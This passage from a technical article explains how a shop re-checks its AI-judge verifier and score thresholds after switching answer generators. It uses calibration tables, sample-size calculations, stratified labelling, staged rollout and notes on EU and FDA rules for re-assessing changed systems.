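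In the same benchmark, generating new answers and scoring them with the calibrated judge ranked 94% of version pairs correctly, compared with 47% for reweighting the logs.

Passing the audit doesn't show that a threshold still works, because errors at different scores can cancel. The switch to B is an example.

| Score | Share of B's drafts | Share right, predicted from A | Share of B's drafts that are right |
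|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 77.7% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 13.6% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Below 0.7 | 8.7% | 18.2% | 31.0% |
| All | 100% | 91.2% | 90.0% |

The predictions are 14 points too high for drafts scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 and 13 points too low for those scoring below 0.7. Overall they are only 1.2 points too high, and an audit with 200 random labels would detect a gap that small about 11% of the time. Yet 4.4% of the released answers are wrong, more than twice the 1.9% expected from A's rates. Landesberg and Narayan suggest using 50 to 200 labels per version for the basic audit and checking score ranges separately when the overall average is not enough. A shop that wants to keep its threshold needs to check the ranges separately.

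### Working out how many labels to buy

Suppose the shop wants to know whether B's released answers are worse than the 2.6% error share it accepted with A. If the true share is 4.4%, an 80% chance of detecting the rise in a one-sided test at the 5% level requires

n = [1.645 × √(0.0256 × 0.9744) + 0.84 × √(0.0438 × 0.9562)]² / (0.0438 − 0.0256)² ≈ 560 labelled released drafts.

At two minutes each, that is about 19 hours of work. The formula treats 2.6% as a fixed standard. If the shop also had to estimate A's share again, it would need about 1,250 released drafts from each generator.

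The same number of labels gives a less precise estimate of f, which depends only on wrong drafts. A random sample of 560 of B's drafts contains about 56 wrong ones, so a measured f of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.53. The whole interval lies above 0.23, the level at which B's released answers become less reliable than A's. But it includes 0.33, the level above which B costs more than A, so the shop still couldn't tell whether the upgrade had raised its costs.

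Sampling by score band finds more of the mistakes. The shop divides the drafts into bands by score and labels a random sample from each, labeling a larger fraction of the drafts in bands where mistakes are common.

| Score | Drafts a week | Drafts labelled | Wrong among those labelled | Drafts each label stands for | Estimated wrong drafts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 77,700 | 280 | 4 | 277.5 | 1,110 |
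| 0.7 to 0.9 | 13,600 | 160 | 33 | 85 | 2,805 |
| Below 0.7 | 8,700 | 120 | 83 | 72.5 | 6,018 |
| Total | 100,000 | 560 | 120 | | 9,933 |

The sample now contains 120 wrong drafts instead of 56. As with the rephrased questions, the shop has to scale each count up to the size of its group:

f = (1,110 + 2,805) / 9,933 = 0.39.

The raw counts would give 37/120, or 0.31, and an error rate for B of 21% instead of 10%. With the weights, the interval for f narrows to about 9 points either way. A plain random sample would need almost 1,200 labels to get an interval that narrow.

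The shop shouldn't take too many labels away from the top band, because one more mistake among those 280 drafts would add 278 to the weekly estimate. It can use fewer labels below 0.7 instead, since reviewers will read every draft there anyway once B is in use. The reviewers' verdicts can serve as labels if they check the facts carefully and don't see the scores.

If the shop chooses hard cases without knowing how common they are, however, it has no weights to apply. In Crayton's sample of mostly difficult responses, 67% of the scorer's flags on one neutral prompt were right, compared with 96% in the balanced sample.

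Crayton's experiment also shows that a small calibration sample can leave estimates very uncertain. With 48 responses per prompt, the scorer wrongly flagged from 2.6% to 33.3% of acceptable responses across prompts, but a statistical test did not rule out equal true rates. A Rogan-Gladen correction based on two of these samples estimated the difference between two prompts at 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to +19.7). Labelling all 300 matched pairs directly gave an estimate of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8).

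Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between error rates of around 20% to 30% takes about 292 relevant responses per condition. When the shop compares f between generators, only wrong drafts are relevant, and it would need a random sample of about 2,900 of B's drafts to get 292 wrong ones.

### Keeping, moving or replacing each check

The shop can now repeat the Learn then Test procedure with B's drafts. With 500 random drafts and the same 5% limit on escaped errors, the expected counts give these results:

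| Threshold | Wrong among accepted drafts | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 of 389 (1.5%) | 3.0% | Passes |
| 0.7 | 20 of 457 (4.4%) | 6.3% | Fails |

The shop should therefore move the threshold to 0.9, which was also the cheaper choice for B in the earlier comparison. The banded sample can't be used directly in this calculation because its drafts have unequal weights. An operator that needs the guarantee should collect the random sample first, then label more drafts in particular bands if it still has questions.

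Re-tuning the threshold is the natural first remedy. It needs no new software and works as long as correct drafts still tend to score higher than incorrect ones. If length or style has distorted the scores, the operator can also take length into account when converting scores into expected quality. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, including length raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. It might help with generator C, whose brief answers get low scores even when they are correct.

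A threshold can't separate right and wrong drafts that have the same score. Retraining the judge on the new generator's mistakes may help in that case, although Singh and colleagues measured gains that ranged from small to 7.6 points. A retrained judge also produces new scores, so the operator has to set the threshold again, using labelled drafts held out of the training. An operator that rents its judge may lose the ability to retrain it. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers won't be able to start new training jobs, and the judges they have already fine-tuned will shut down with their base models. An operator that expects to retrain its judge regularly would be safer with an open-weight model that it can keep.

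A different kind of check makes sense when the escaped errors are similar. Suppose half of the 4,000 errors that B releases each week at 0.7 apply the wrong product's refund rule. A program that looks up the product and its rule could stop those 2,000 errors. If it rejected no correct answers, the total cost at 0.7 would fall from 48.7 to 30.7 per 100 answers, below the 34.3 for a threshold of 0.9 alone. Building the program takes more work than changing the threshold, but the same program would also check the next generator's answers. The shop should therefore read the 37 wrong drafts that its banded sample found above 0.7 before it pays for a new judge.

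### Releasing the new generator with a way back

The shop can then release B in stages, as with any other change. In the first stage, it can send all of B's drafts to human review, whatever their scores. With 5% of traffic, B would write about 700 drafts a day, so the shop would have 560 random labels within a day, and someone would read every answer from B before a customer got it. This also tests the verifier on the live service, where B's drafts may differ from those in the trial runs.

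Each generator needs its own threshold while both are running. The software has to record which generator wrote each draft, so that A's drafts are checked against 0.7 and B's against 0.9. If the shop rolled back to A but left the threshold at 0.9, the cost would rise from 42.0 to 49.4 per 100 answers, mostly because of unnecessary reviews.

Once the provider shuts A down, the shop can no longer switch back to it. So the shop should finish the release some weeks before the shutdown, or test a third model that could replace B.

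### Full re-validation or a lighter check

Labelling 560 drafts after every small edit would be slow, so an operator may prefer a light check that triggers full re-validation only when something looks wrong. The light check should include some labelled drafts, because the operator can't interpret a change in the share of accepted drafts without them.

For a light check, the shop could rerun a fixed set of requests, compare the scores with earlier ones, and label 60 drafts that score between 0.7 and 0.9. Comparing these 60 labels from B with the 107 from A would give the shop about an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 93% right to 79%. The check would probably miss new mistakes that score above 0.9.

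Shire and Kim's check needs less labeling because it reuses stored harmless prompts, which stay harmless whichever model receives them. It doesn't carry over directly to checking answers, because each new generator's answers need fresh labels.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the volume of answers. Leaving B's threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.9 loses the shop the equivalent of 14,400 reviews a week, while the 560 labels needed for full re-validation cost about as much as 560 reviews. If such a fault would otherwise last four weeks, full re-validation is worthwhile when the chance of the fault is above 1%. An operator with 1,000 answers a week would lose the equivalent of only 576 reviews over four weeks, so the same labels would barely be worthwhile even if the fault were certain.

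| Policy for 20 changes a year, four of them new models | Labels a year | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-validation every time | 11,200 | 370 |
| Full for new models, light for the rest | About 3,600 | 120 |

The second total allows for a 5% false-alarm rate in the light checks. For an operator of the shop's size, full re-validation is worthwhile for every new model version and every change in reasoning effort. After a minor prompt edit, the operator can start with the light check. The operator should also repeat the full measurement once or twice a year, because several small changes can each pass the light check and still add up to a large one.

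### Rules that require re-assessment after a change

Some operators have a legal duty to re-assess a changed system. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, *The National Law Review* reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what effects they could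 have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A shop's support assistant would probably fall outside both sets of rules, but a company covered by either has a strong reason to write its re-validation procedure, including the pass marks, before it needs to upgrade.
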